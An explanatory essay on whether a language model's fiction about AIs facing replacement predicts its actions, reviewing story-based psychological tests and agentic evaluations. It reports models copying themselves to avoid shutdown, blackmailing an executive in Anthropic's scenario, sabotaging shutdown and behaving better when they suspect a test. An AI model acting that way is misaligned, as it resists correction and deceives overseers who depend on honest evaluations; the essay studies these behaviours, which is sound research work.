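# Do an AI Model's Stories Predict Its Actions? Predictive Validity and Controls for Genre

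## Stories as evidence about the model that writes them

When someone asks a large language model for a story about an artificial intelligence, the model has to give that character goals. Psychologists have long used the stories people tell about ambiguous pictures as clues about the teller, and some researchers now try the same with language models. It is unclear whether a model's stories predict its actions.

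Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a story about an AI whose company plans to replace it with a newer system. The chatbot writes a story in which the AI finds the announcement in a mail archive, waits for the night shift, and copies itself to another server, though the user did not mention escape. What can the user infer about the chatbot from this story?

A story in which an AI character resists being replaced can be read in at least three ways. On the shared-goal reading, the model has some tendency of its own to avoid replacement, and that tendency came out in the character. On the genre reading, the model learned from science fiction that an AI in this position usually resists, and it continued the pattern. On the user-pleasing reading, the model guessed that someone who asks for a story about a doomed AI probably wants some drama, and it provided that. All three could be partly true of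 one story, and the story alone can't distinguish them, because each predicts much the same plot. Their predictions differ once the model has tools and faces replacement itself. The shared-goal reading then predicts resistance, the user-pleasing reading predicts that the model will do whatever the people in charge seem to want, and the genre reading predicts little unless the model treats the real situation as another story.

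People already disagree in this way about a real experiment. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, told a London audience about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself onto another server. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined the transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research. The researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They had also planted a company email that announced the shutdown and explained how the model might copy itself. The essay describes chatbots as "yes, and" improv machines, which roughly combines the genre and user-pleasing readings.

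Hinton's defence was that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will see that it must survive to do what people asked. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called that an assumption about how intelligence works, and said that a person sent for coffee does not start by accumulating resources. The prompt does seem to make the experiment useless as evidence of a spontaneous wish to survive. The experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a model with a strong goal and an obvious opportunity to act on it will sometimes do so.

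### Some terms

A base model is trained only to predict how a text continues. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, it has no default personality and mimics the author of whatever text it receives. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer as an assistant. The character it learns to play when talking with users is the Assistant, capitalized to distinguish it from the software.

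A disposition is a model's stable tendency to choose one kind of action over another across situations. A story-elicited disposition is one inferred from the goals and choices of characters in the model's stories. In an agentic task, the model uses tools over several steps, and its outputs change its environment. It might send an email, delete a file or, as in one well-known test, blackmail an engineer.

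A genre convention is something readers expect to happen in a certain kind of story, whoever writes it. A trope is a single recurring plot element. For example, science fiction has a convention that trouble follows when humans try to switch off an intelligent machine, and one trope that meets this expectation is the machine escaping to another server.

Models draw on stock material when they write stories. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept reusing a few names in stories about artificial humans, including Adam, Ava and Victor. Victor was often the creator, as in *Frankenstein*. But stories also have features specific to the model that wrote them. *StoryScope* (2026) looked for narrative features that distinguish one author's stories from another's. The most distinctive feature was how strongly events escalate for Claude, and the role of gossip and rumour for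 GPT. These are storytelling habits, though, which are quite different from a disposition to escape shutdown.

### Authors, characters and the Assistant

Writing crime novels doesn't make someone a murder suspect. Evidence from the novelist's life, such as friends' accounts, letters and a police record or the lack of one, is a better guide to the novelist's aims than any character could be. An author can also understand a villain's aims well enough to portray them convincingly without sharing them.

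An author has a life outside the writing, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for a chat model. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), a blog post from the first weeks of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, argued that the model is the author of a character in the conversation, and that this character is no more real than Hamlet. If so, a user who asks for a story about a doomed AI is asking a fictional character to write it. The underlying model writes the Assistant, which in turn writes the AI in the story. Both characters are AIs, and the model learned to write both partly from the same books, films and forum posts. The usual reason for separating author from character is therefore somewhat weaker here than it is for crime novelists, whose own personalities do not come from crime novels.

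In 2022 a writer known as Janus proposed that a language model is best understood as a simulator, and the characters it produces as simulacra, which exist only while the simulation runs. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this proposal using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. On this account, the model likewise maintains a distribution of possible characters, which the conversation narrows.

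Each story is only one sample of what the model might write. A second request might produce a story about an AI that trains its successor and retires gracefully, so any story score has to come from many stories. Even if those stories agree, that isn't enough to show that they reveal something about the model, since a strong genre convention would also make them agree.

Shanahan and colleagues also held that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM", which would mean the shared-goal reading has no underlying character to describe. They limited this claim to the base model and thought the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down after further training. They found it perhaps somewhat reassuring that a chatbot with an apparent survival instinct is only playing a part, but they warned readers not to rely on that for comfort. The AI that turns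 on humans to save itself is a familiar character from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*, and a model with access to email or a bank account can play that character with real consequences.

The simulator idea is still useful for chat models because developers build them on top of base models, and, as *preface to simulacra and simulators* points out, most of what a chatbot knows about the world comes from that first stage of training. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that developers asked models to play an Assistant character nobody had properly written, and that the models filled the gaps partly with what people say about AI. Some replies to the essay were less pessimistic. Richard Ngo thought that human identities start out just as underspecified, and Chris Leong noted that companies now write much more detailed descriptions of the character they want. Still,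 an early description of the Assistant would likely leave out how it responds to being replaced, and science fiction contains many examples a model could use to fill that gap.

### The persona selection model

The fullest recent version of this line of thought is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They aim to state the basic idea plainly and collect the evidence, and they don't claim that the idea is original. They use "persona" to mean a character that a model can simulate.

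The formal statement of the persona selection model has four steps.

1. Training on text teaches the base model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what an "Assistant" might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative.
2. Further training acts as evidence. When developers train on an input x and an output y, hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and hypotheses on which it would answer differently lose weight.
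3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the context of a conversation continue to affect which Assistant turns up.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine what the finished system does. To predict the system, ask what the Assistant would do.

The second step resembles Bayes' rule: a persona's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability that it would produce y given x. Suppose a malicious Assistant starts with 1% of the weight and an ordinary one with 99%, and the malicious one is twenty times likelier to slip a security hole into a user's code. Training on one such example moves the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, which gives the malicious persona about 17% of the weight. The theory uses this shift to explain why, in experiments, models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm humans. If the user in the training example asks for insecure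 code, both personas would write it, so the odds don't change, and in experiments the wider malice doesn't appear either. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Stories written on request are hard to use as evidence about the model. When a user asks for a story about a threatened AI, a contented Assistant could write an escape as readily as a resentful one. If a model averse to shutdown wrote an escape 60% of the time and an indifferent model did so 50% of the time, twelve escapes in twenty stories would raise the odds of aversion by a factor of only about 1.5. The strength of the evidence depends on how far apart the two rates are, which no one can determine from the stories alone.

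Two of the paper's observations bear on the rates, and they support different conclusions. In one, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the opening of its private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips, so even this first-person confession looks like a convention of the genre.

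The other observation comes from a coin-toss experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave the model a message in the user's voice that promised the Assistant a harmless probability problem on heads and a script for poisoning a city's water on tails, and that broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants it consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model mostly stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. One explanation in the paper is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely to appear in everything the model writes. If those traits can affect a coin toss, they may also affect a protagonist, which is probably the best argument that stories hold some information about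 the model. The argument is modest because the model had only one word to fill in, no genre pulled the other way, and the preference was about as strong as a chat model's preferences get.

The theory's proponents stress that it leaves much open. They don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent character across contexts, or that it explains everything a chat model does. At one extreme, the underlying model might have alien aims and use the Assistant as a mask, in which case neither the Assistant nor its fiction would reveal much. At the other, the model might be a neutral engine, and only the characters would have goals. An intermediate possibility matters more for stories. The model may be simulating a whole narrative in which a helpful Assistant goes bad, even though nothing in the Assistant's psychology points that way. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general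 readers, adds that longer and heavier training after the base-model stage might make future systems less like personas.

### Why ask for a story at all

Asking the model outright whether it would resist replacement is simpler than interpreting its stories, but developers have usually trained for such questions. Marks and colleagues discuss the option of training a model to give a stock reply when users ask about an AI's emotions. A model with that training will give the reply whatever its other dispositions are. Even without a stock reply, a chat model has learned what a good answer sounds like.

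*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models personas with known traits or mental-health risks and compared ordinary questionnaires with indirect tests, in which the model told stories about ambiguous pictures, described inkblots and completed sentences. The classic questionnaires are probably in the training text, so a model may repeat memorised answers, and it is easy to see which answers look right. When the researchers framed the session so that some answers looked more socially desirable, questionnaire results shifted in a consistent direction, most of all on suicidal thoughts, while results on the indirect tests showed almost no such shift. Over a simulated course of counselling, which should change a depression score, the indirect score moved about ten times as much as the questionnaire score when the underlying model was Qwen3.

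The questionnaires still did slightly better on plain personality traits. The study scored the tests against personas that the researchers had assigned, so the results show that indirect tests can recover an assigned role, but not what a model does when it has tools and no assigned role. The method also inherits an assumption from the original human test. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, which is that people's responses to the pictures reflect hidden emotions, desires and conflicts. Whether a language model has anything hidden to reflect is an open question. A request for a story about an AI facing replacement also reveals more about its purpose than an inkblot does, and a capable chat model may well recognise it as a test.

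Comparing models' stories with their behaviour would settle the matter. A researcher could score several models by the share of their stories in which the AI evades replacement, then give the same models an agentic task in which they could do so themselves. If the high scorers resist replacement more often, the score has predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts separately measured behaviour. Genre might still explain the whole result, because a model that has absorbed the rogue-AI trope could reproduce it in both the stories and the task. The research therefore needs to test whether a model's stories forecast its actions, and whether they do so any better than a forecaster who knew only the genre.

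## How stories have been used as tests, in people and in language models

Psychologists have tried to forecast behaviour from stories since the 1930s. Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray published the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) in 1935. It has 31 cards, including one blank card. Most show an ambiguous social scene, such as a young woman gripping the shoulders of a young man who seems to be pulling away from her. The examiner asks for a story about each card, covering what led up to the scene, what is happening, what the characters are thinking and feeling, and how it ends. Murray assumed that the teller usually identifies with the main character and tells the story from that character's point of view, which is the shared-goal reading applied to people.

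Murray recommended about twenty cards over two sessions. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) reported that most examiners used between five and twelve, and that few used a fixed system to score the stories. In one survey of nearly 100 psychologists who worked in juvenile and family courts, only 3% used one and the rest relied on intuition.

Researchers have scored stories more systematically than clinicians have. The best-known scoring scheme, which David McClelland and colleagues published in 1953, measures the need for achievement. People write stories about a handful of pictures, and coders follow detailed written rules for spotting achievement imagery. Researchers developed such schemes by arousing a motive experimentally and looking at how people's stories changed. An image counts towards the achievement score because people use it more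 when their desire to achieve has just been aroused, which is a better reason for counting it than a clinician's hunch.

### What the stories predict in people

Two meta-analyses, Spangler (1992) and Collins, Hanges and Locke (2004), found a positive correlation between achievement scores from stories and performance, including career success. Macmillan's *11.3 Achievement Needs*, a section of a psychology textbook, cites both.

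The same scores barely correlate with what people say about themselves. Spangler pooled 36 correlations between story and questionnaire measures of achievement motivation and found an average of 0.088, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, did the same for three motives, with 56 samples and 6,151 people. They estimated an overall correlation of 0.13, which means the two kinds of measure share less than 2% of their variance. The correlation was 0.139 for achievement, 0.116 for affiliation and 0.038 for power, the last of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

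McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued in 1989 that stories measure implicit motives, which people don't know they have, while questionnaires measure self-attributed motives, which are part of how people see themselves. On this view, stories should better predict what people do over years without direction, such as building a career, and questionnaires should better predict behaviour in structured tasks, such as solving anagrams in a laboratory. If this division carried over to language models, stories would predict behaviour better in long tasks with loose instructions than in short tests with an obvious right answer. But that is only an analogy, because the theory rests on two distinct motivational systems in the human brain.

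The low correlation might also simply mean that one of the two measures doesn't measure much, and it doesn't show which one. If a chat model says it would accept replacement and then writes AI characters who fight being replaced, the mismatch alone is no reason to trust the stories.

Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb reviewed the wider TAT literature and concluded that research supports a small number of scores from the TAT and the Rorschach inkblot test, but not the substantial majority. One TAT score for emotional tone didn't distinguish between psychotic, neurotic and ordinary war veterans. But in two samples of inpatients with schizophrenia, ratings of emotional health from TAT stories correlated at 0.63 and 0.64 with the number of days they spent in hospital over six months. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb described such positive findings as fairly isolated and said that most had not yet been replicated.

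In 1954 Mussen and Naylor tested something close to the question about AI. They found that among 29 delinquent boys, those who told more aggressive stories tended to behave more aggressively. Two later studies did not find this relationship.

The review also describes how the TAT can become impossible to refute. If someone tells violent stories and behaves violently, the stories predicted the behavior. If that person behaves meekly instead, many clinicians, as one critic observed, would still count the stories as correct, saying that the person is aggressive underneath and afraid to show it. If a trait appears in someone's behavior but not in their stories, clinicians can say that the person is repressing it. Researchers can make similar excuses for language models. If a model writes stories about rebellious AIs and behaves well, they can say that it is hiding its aims. If it writes about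 placid AIs and behaves badly, they can say that safety training removed the rebellion from its fiction. Either explanation might be true, but if a researcher will accept both after seeing the results, no result can count against the test.

The stories also may not add anything to what is already known. In one study, clinical psychologists tried to tell psychiatric patients from nurses. They were right 88% of the time with a standard personality questionnaire, and 80% of the time when they also had the TAT. In another study, adding TAT scores to interview data explained at most 2% more of the variation in personality needs. For AI stories, the equivalent of the questionnaire or interview is knowledge of the genre, which takes no effort to collect.

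Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, agreed that misuse of tests is a real problem but called the review of the literature slanted. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that some TAT scores are valid. Evidence for the achievement score doesn't support a score for another trait, so a score for resisting shutdown would need its own evidence.

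### Picture tests for language models

Several groups have given versions of the TAT to models that can process images. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, showed 30 of the cards to GPT-4o and QvQ-72B with much the same instructions a person would receive. They scored the stories on the SCORS-G, a clinical scale with eight dimensions, including how complex the characters are, how well they manage aggression and how coherent their identity is. Each dimension is scored from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more mature functioning. Llama 3.1 405B annotated the stories, and OpenAI's o1 then wrote a psychological report on GPT-4o and QvQ-72B.

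GPT-4o's scores mostly fell between 3 and 5, while QvQ's stayed closer to 4. On a single card, GPT-4o scored 1 for both emotional tone and aggression. This is less alarming than it sounds, because any story centred on a clear aggressive event seems to get the lowest mark for aggression under the scoring criteria, and one grim picture can prompt such a story.

*Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* is a more careful study. It covered fifteen models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Each model wrote three stories per card under each of three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 63 stories across seven cards. To choose models for scoring, the researchers tested candidates on 90 stories that trained raters had already scored. They selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. These models' scores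 differed from the trained raters' by about 0.6 of a point on average, and their rankings of the stories correlated with the raters' at between 0.60 and 0.68.

The fifteen storytellers did best on understanding why people act as they do and on drawing complex characters, with averages above 6. They did worst on aggression, self-esteem and investment in moral standards, with averages from 4.92 to 5.54. The researchers suggest that training discourages models from writing hostile material, but their design could not separate this from a real limit on what the models can portray. The difference matters for stories about shutdown, because a model that has learned to avoid writing hostile material may write gentle AI characters regardless of how it would act when given tools.

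There are other reasons to doubt that these scores describe anything like character. Newer and larger models generally scored higher, from 5.1 for Llama 3.2 to 6.7 for GPT-5, so the scale may partly measure how well a model writes. In people, too, the dimensions for complexity and social understanding correlate with intelligence. The picture also affects the score. The lowest averages came from a silhouette against a bright window and a huddled figure with a gun nearby, and those two cards lower people's scores as well. All four scoring models also wrote stories, so they may have favored their own. GPT-5 scored highest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet third, although GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score especially well.

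The two studies also used the original cards, which may have been in the models' training data. Kundu and Goswami thought this was unlikely because the images are hard to find online. Wang and colleagues, who developed the GenPT tests, showed a TAT card to Gemini, which named the test, gave a card number and listed the common interpretations. Gemini's answer also mentioned GenPT by name, so it apparently had some information about the project, which weakens the demonstration. Wang and colleagues still took the sensible precaution of generating new pictures and inkblots.

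A GenPT session uses eight pictures, ten inkblots and twenty unfinished sentences. One model responds to them as an assigned persona. A second model scores the responses, then uses the scores to guess the persona's traits or mental-health risks. Using the same set of responses, the researchers tried three small models as the scorer: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Intern-S1-mini.

The results depended heavily on the choice of scorer. Fifteen personas had a known level of suicide risk on a four-level scale. Qwen3 identified the level correctly for six of them, Phi-4-mini for four and Intern-S1 for one. Random guessing would get about four. The questionnaire got three, so the indirect test's apparent advantage on suicide risk, 40% against 20%, is a difference of three personas and depends on using Qwen3 as the scorer. The shift in depression scores after counselling was 0.80 of a level with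 Qwen3, 0.07 with Intern-S1 and zero with Phi-4-mini.

These details also weaken the finding that the indirect tests resist pressure to look good. When the researchers changed the framing of the session, the new risk scores agreed with the old ones at roughly the chance level, and sometimes below it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of personas. Whatever the cause, if a measure's scores are nearly unrelated on two occasions, they will not drift steadily in one direction, so the lack of drift is only weak evidence that the tests resist pressure.

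None of the three studies checked a score against behaviour or asked for stories about AI. The multimodal study compared its scoring models with human raters, and Kundu and Goswami described the profiles without comparing them to an outside criterion.

### Fables about AIs and humans

Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, did ask for such stories, disguised as fairy tales about animals. In their prompt, a user says their child would like a very long fairy tale about two animals, and asks for one that is secretly a metaphor for one of six topics. These included the coexistence of humans and AI, the ideal relationship between two AIs, and "your situation". Seven animals were combined into 21 pairs, such as an octopus and a hedgehog.

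Each model wrote as three narrators. The first had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). The second received the leaked instructions for Microsoft's early-2023 Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney. The third received only the line "You are Sydney", so the model had to rely on whatever its training text contained about that chatbot, which had become famous for its strange remarks to users. The paper describes a planned 4,536 fables from twelve models but lists only eleven models.

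Under the original Bing instructions, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests for fables, and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude and not Sydney, but then wrote the fable anyway. Every model had trouble with the topic "your situation" under those instructions. Across the narrators, fables on that topic tended to be short, while those about AI and humans were generally long.

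Refusals like these make dispositions hard to score because they cluster where a story would come closest to being about the model itself. An average over the completed stories leaves out the most relevant cases, so researchers should at least report the refusal rate beside the score. The stories and the agentic task also need to use the same persona. If their system prompts differ, a failed prediction might only mean that the two measured different characters.

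When the available animals included an octopus, models tended to make it the AI, and some named it Loom. Models also favoured weaving as a metaphor elsewhere in the corpus. A many-armed animal is an obvious choice for a system that does many things at once, and human writers might well choose it too, so the octopus may not be a self-portrait. Older models tended to name all the little animals Pip.

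Milička and Bednářová built the corpus for others to analyse and did not code the characters' goals. They list open questions, such as whether the AI is subordinate in these stories and how conflicts between AIs and humans end. Answering them would take a coding scheme.

### From a story to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to score models on how often the AI characters in their stories resist replacement. The researcher might request an 800-word story in which an AI system learns that its company will replace it next month. The prompt should not mention escape or hint at a lesson, because the aim is to see what the model adds. The researcher should also use more than one wording, because in the multimodal TAT study, three instructions with the same meaning produced detectably different scores on two of the eight dimensions, and on as many as five for some individual models.

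The next step is to sample repeatedly, starting a new conversation each time so that one story can't influence the next. If a model writes resistance half the time, a sample of 20 stories will typically show a rate between 28% and 72%. With 100 stories, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Stories from the same prompt can vary widely. Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, compared protagonists in 4,400 stories by models with those in 200 stories that people had posted on Reddit. They gave the models each writing prompt several times. Only 3% of the prompts produced the same result in every run on whether the protagonist's story reached a clear resolution.

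Then someone has to read the stories and code them. At a minimum, the coder should record what the protagonist is trying to achieve, what it does to get there and what happens in the end. The narrator's attitude needs a separate entry. Three invented stories show why:

| | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's goal | Keep running | Keep running | Keep running |
| Means | Secretly copies itself | Secretly copies itself | Argues its case to the engineers |
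| Outcome | Engineers delete the copy | The copy survives | The company replaces it |
| Narrator's verdict | A betrayal | A liberation | A dignified end |

A coder who looked only at endings would group A with C, since the AI is gone in both. The AI's goal is the same in all three stories. The means are probably the most useful entry for predicting what a model does with tools, because an agentic task can detect secret copying but not a desire to continue. The narrator's verdict may be a better guide to what the model would endorse. Story A could come from a model that knows the rogue-AI plot well and disapproves of it.

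The coding rules also have to settle awkward cases in advance. They must specify whether an AI that copies itself only to finish saving a patient is pursuing its own survival or the patient's, and how to score a story in which the main character is an engineer and the AI is the villain. These cases have no single correct answer, but coders who decide them differently will score the same stories differently.

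To find out whether they do, two coders read the same stories independently. Suppose they judge whether the AI's goal is to avoid replacement in 20 stories:

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 8 | 4 |
| Coder 1: no | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. Some of that agreement is luck. Coder 1 says yes 60% of the time and Coder 2 says yes 50% of the time, so if each were answering at random at those rates, they would both say yes 30% of the time and both say no 20% of the time. Chance alone would give 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

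κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction for chance is largest when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders judge whether the AI in each of 20 stories resists its fate, and almost none do. Both coders answer no for 17 stories and yes for one, and they disagree on the other two, with each coder answering yes for one of them. They agree on 90% of the stories, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.44.

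Published agreement figures vary with the difficulty of the judgement. Brei and colleagues asked experts to classify protagonists on eight literary contrasts, such as transparent versus opaque and complex versus simple, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.56, which is usually called moderate. In *StoryScope*, a model assigned the narrative features, and its agreement with human judges on 240 items averaged 0.84. Five runs of the same model also agreed closely with one another, but that is a weaker check because a model can repeat the same mistake.

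Good agreement between coders is necessary for a valid story measure but far from sufficient. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb describe a TAT score for how far ahead people think. Scorers agreed on it perfectly, but it correlated with almost nothing, including other measures of how far ahead people think. Scorers of the achievement measure usually agree at around 0.80 to 0.90, but internal consistency across a person's stories about different cards is rarely above 0.40, and scores from sessions several weeks apart correlate at only about 0.30. Unreliable scores also limit how strongly a measure can correlate with behaviour.

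Defenders of the TAT have replied to both complaints. They say the cards, unlike the items on a questionnaire, are not meant to be interchangeable, but if so, it is hard to see why anyone would add the scores together. They also say that people who take the test twice feel obliged to invent something new. That explanation does not apply to a language model in a fresh conversation, because it has no memory of its earlier story. If the model's scores vary widely between large samples, the likely causes are the prompt, the coding or the lack of any stable disposition.

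### Storytelling habits that look like dispositions

Even a stable score that all coders agree on may measure only a model's storytelling habits. *StoryScope* describes such habits in the most detail. It derived a writing prompt from each of 10,272 short stories by human authors, gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and described every story using 304 features. Without the style features, a classifier still scored 93.2% at separating human from AI stories, on a measure that balances the two classes. It scored 68.4% at identifying which of the six sources wrote a story, compared with about 17% for guessing.

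Several of the shared habits would directly affect a shutdown score. The protagonist's own choices resolve the plot in 69% of the AI stories and 46% of the human ones, so an AI character that acts to decide its own fate may just be these models' typical protagonist. Another habit would shift the score in the opposite direction. Plots resolve through inner understanding or acceptance in 47% of the AI stories and 27% of the human ones, so a story in which an AI accepts being replaced might just have an ending that is common in these models' fiction.

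The narrator's verdict has the same problem. Narrators explain the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. If a model adds a moral to stories about gardening and divorce, a moral at the end of a story about shutdown isn't strong evidence that the model believes it. Brei and colleagues similarly found that most protagonists written by older and smaller models had a clear resolution, while most human-written ones did not. The proportion also varied with genre.

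A prediction test compares models, so storytelling habits that differ between models are a bigger problem than shared ones, which would leave the comparison intact. In *StoryScope*, Claude's plots escalate less than those of any other source and favour quiet endings. Gemini has the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories tagged as bleak and oppressive. Given the same prompt about a doomed AI, Claude might well write a calm character and Gemini a desperate one. A scorer could then report that Claude is less inclined to resist shutdown, even though the two models' stories would have differed just as much if they had been about a failing marriage.

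Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, measured such preferences without asking the models to write stories. They gave six models a list of 200 ingredients, covering events, style, character and setting, and asked each to choose exactly 20 for planning a story. They ran 2,880 trials, shuffling the list each time. They measured consistency with Jaccard similarity, the number of ingredients that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either.

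With the plainest instructions, GPT-5 averaged 0.31, or about nine shared ingredients out of twenty. Qwen-Max averaged 0.08, or about three, when random choices would share two. This suggests that GPT-5 has consistent story preferences and Qwen-Max has hardly any. The choice of model typically made more difference than asking for quality or creativity.

Jung and colleagues call these patterns dispositions, meaning stable regularities in a model's output under repeated, controlled conditions. A fondness for certain plots fits this definition, which doesn't require the regularity to appear outside the task. A disposition to resist shutdown, however, must also appear outside it. Consistency scores can also miss changes in content. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be an optimistic writer and then a pessimistic one, its scores were nearly the same, although it chose quite different ingredients.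 A researcher who wants to compare models on shutdown stories therefore needs a baseline for each model, taken from stories with no AI in them and coded for escalation, acceptance and the narrator's moralising.

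## How to test whether stories predict actions

Psychologists call the outcome that a test is supposed to predict the "criterion". For a story score, an agentic task supplies that outcome, so it is the "criterion task". Choosing this task takes as much care as choosing the stories, because a badly designed task can make a worthless score look accurate.

### What the criterion task needs

If the stories are about an AI that learns its company will replace it next month, the task should put the model in the same position. The model might work as a company's email agent, learn that a newer system is about to take over, and have access to a setting that would delay the switch. A general test of misconduct is a worse choice because a model may cheat on coding problems and still accept replacement. If its shutdown stories failed to predict the cheating, we would learn little about the stories.

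The model also has to act through tools. If the researcher only describes the situation and asks what the model would do, the answer is another story, written in the first person. With tools, the researcher can check afterwards whether the setting has changed, rather than rely on the model's report.

The prompt should do as little as possible to suggest the bad act. In the Apollo Research test that Hinton described, the researchers had told the model that nothing mattered except its goal, which makes defiance hard to tell from obedience. The model should also have an honest option, such as raising an objection with an engineer. The rules have to be clear too. In some well-known experiments, models working through maths problems sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that follow-up analysis attributed much of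 this to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

Finally, the task should look like ordinary work, since a model that recognises a test may do what it expects the testers to approve of. A researcher can check for realism by mixing transcripts of the task with transcripts of real use and asking models to tell them apart. This check is imperfect because a model might be able to sort transcripts from the outside without knowing when it is being tested itself, a distinction drawn in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025).

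### The blackmail scenario

The best-known candidate for a criterion task is an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an email agent at a fictional company. The company's emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut Alex down at 5 p.m. and that Johnson, who is married, is having an affair. They also imply that colleagues have failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody senior to him can be reached in time.

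Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. In one version, the system prompt gave the model a goal, serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. These are the blackmail rates for five of the models:

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
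|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

The second version, in which only the model's own survival is at stake, better matches stories about an AI that wants to keep running. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed Johnson most of the time when they had a goal to protect, but almost never in this version. A story score that predicted blackmail well in the first version could easily fail in the second.

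Anthropic also ran a control version with no threat and no conflict of goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. This shows that the threat or the conflict caused the behaviour, but it doesn't help us tell which reading of the stories is right. A model that wants to survive has no reason to blackmail Johnson if nobody is replacing it, and a model continuing a thriller has no reason to either, because the scenario no longer sets up a thriller.

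The scenario only partly meets the requirement for tool use. In an early demonstration, Claude operated a real computer with a simulated email program. For the comparison across models, Anthropic supplied the emails as text in the prompt and each model replied in text, which is fairly close to continuing a story.

### When the model suspects a test

In a further experiment, Anthropic added a notice to the system prompt telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should work out which before acting. Over 500 runs, the model said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed Johnson in 6.5% of those runs. It said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those runs. In the remaining runs, it didn't commit to either answer.

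Believing that someone is checking may make the model behave better, but the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random. Reasoning that takes the threat seriously might lead a model both to call the situation real and to resort to blackmail. Anthropic added that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its actions. Whatever the cause, an average over all the runs mixes two very different rates. If two models behave identically whenever they believe a situation is real, the one that suspects a test more often may still get the better score.

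Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on this test, after changes to the company's safety training. But Anthropic had declined to report full results for Haiku 4.5 in that model's system card. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explained that the model had often remarked on being in a test, in all three of the suite's scenarios, so the company didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. The perfect scores probably come partly from a better disposition and partly from the models recognising the test.

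Researchers have tried to measure how much a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test by suppressing the internal representations associated with that suspicion. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. So suspicion seems to explain some of that model's good behaviour but far from all of it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Counting voiced suspicions misses any that the model doesn't write down, a concern that *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises about Anthropic's assessments.

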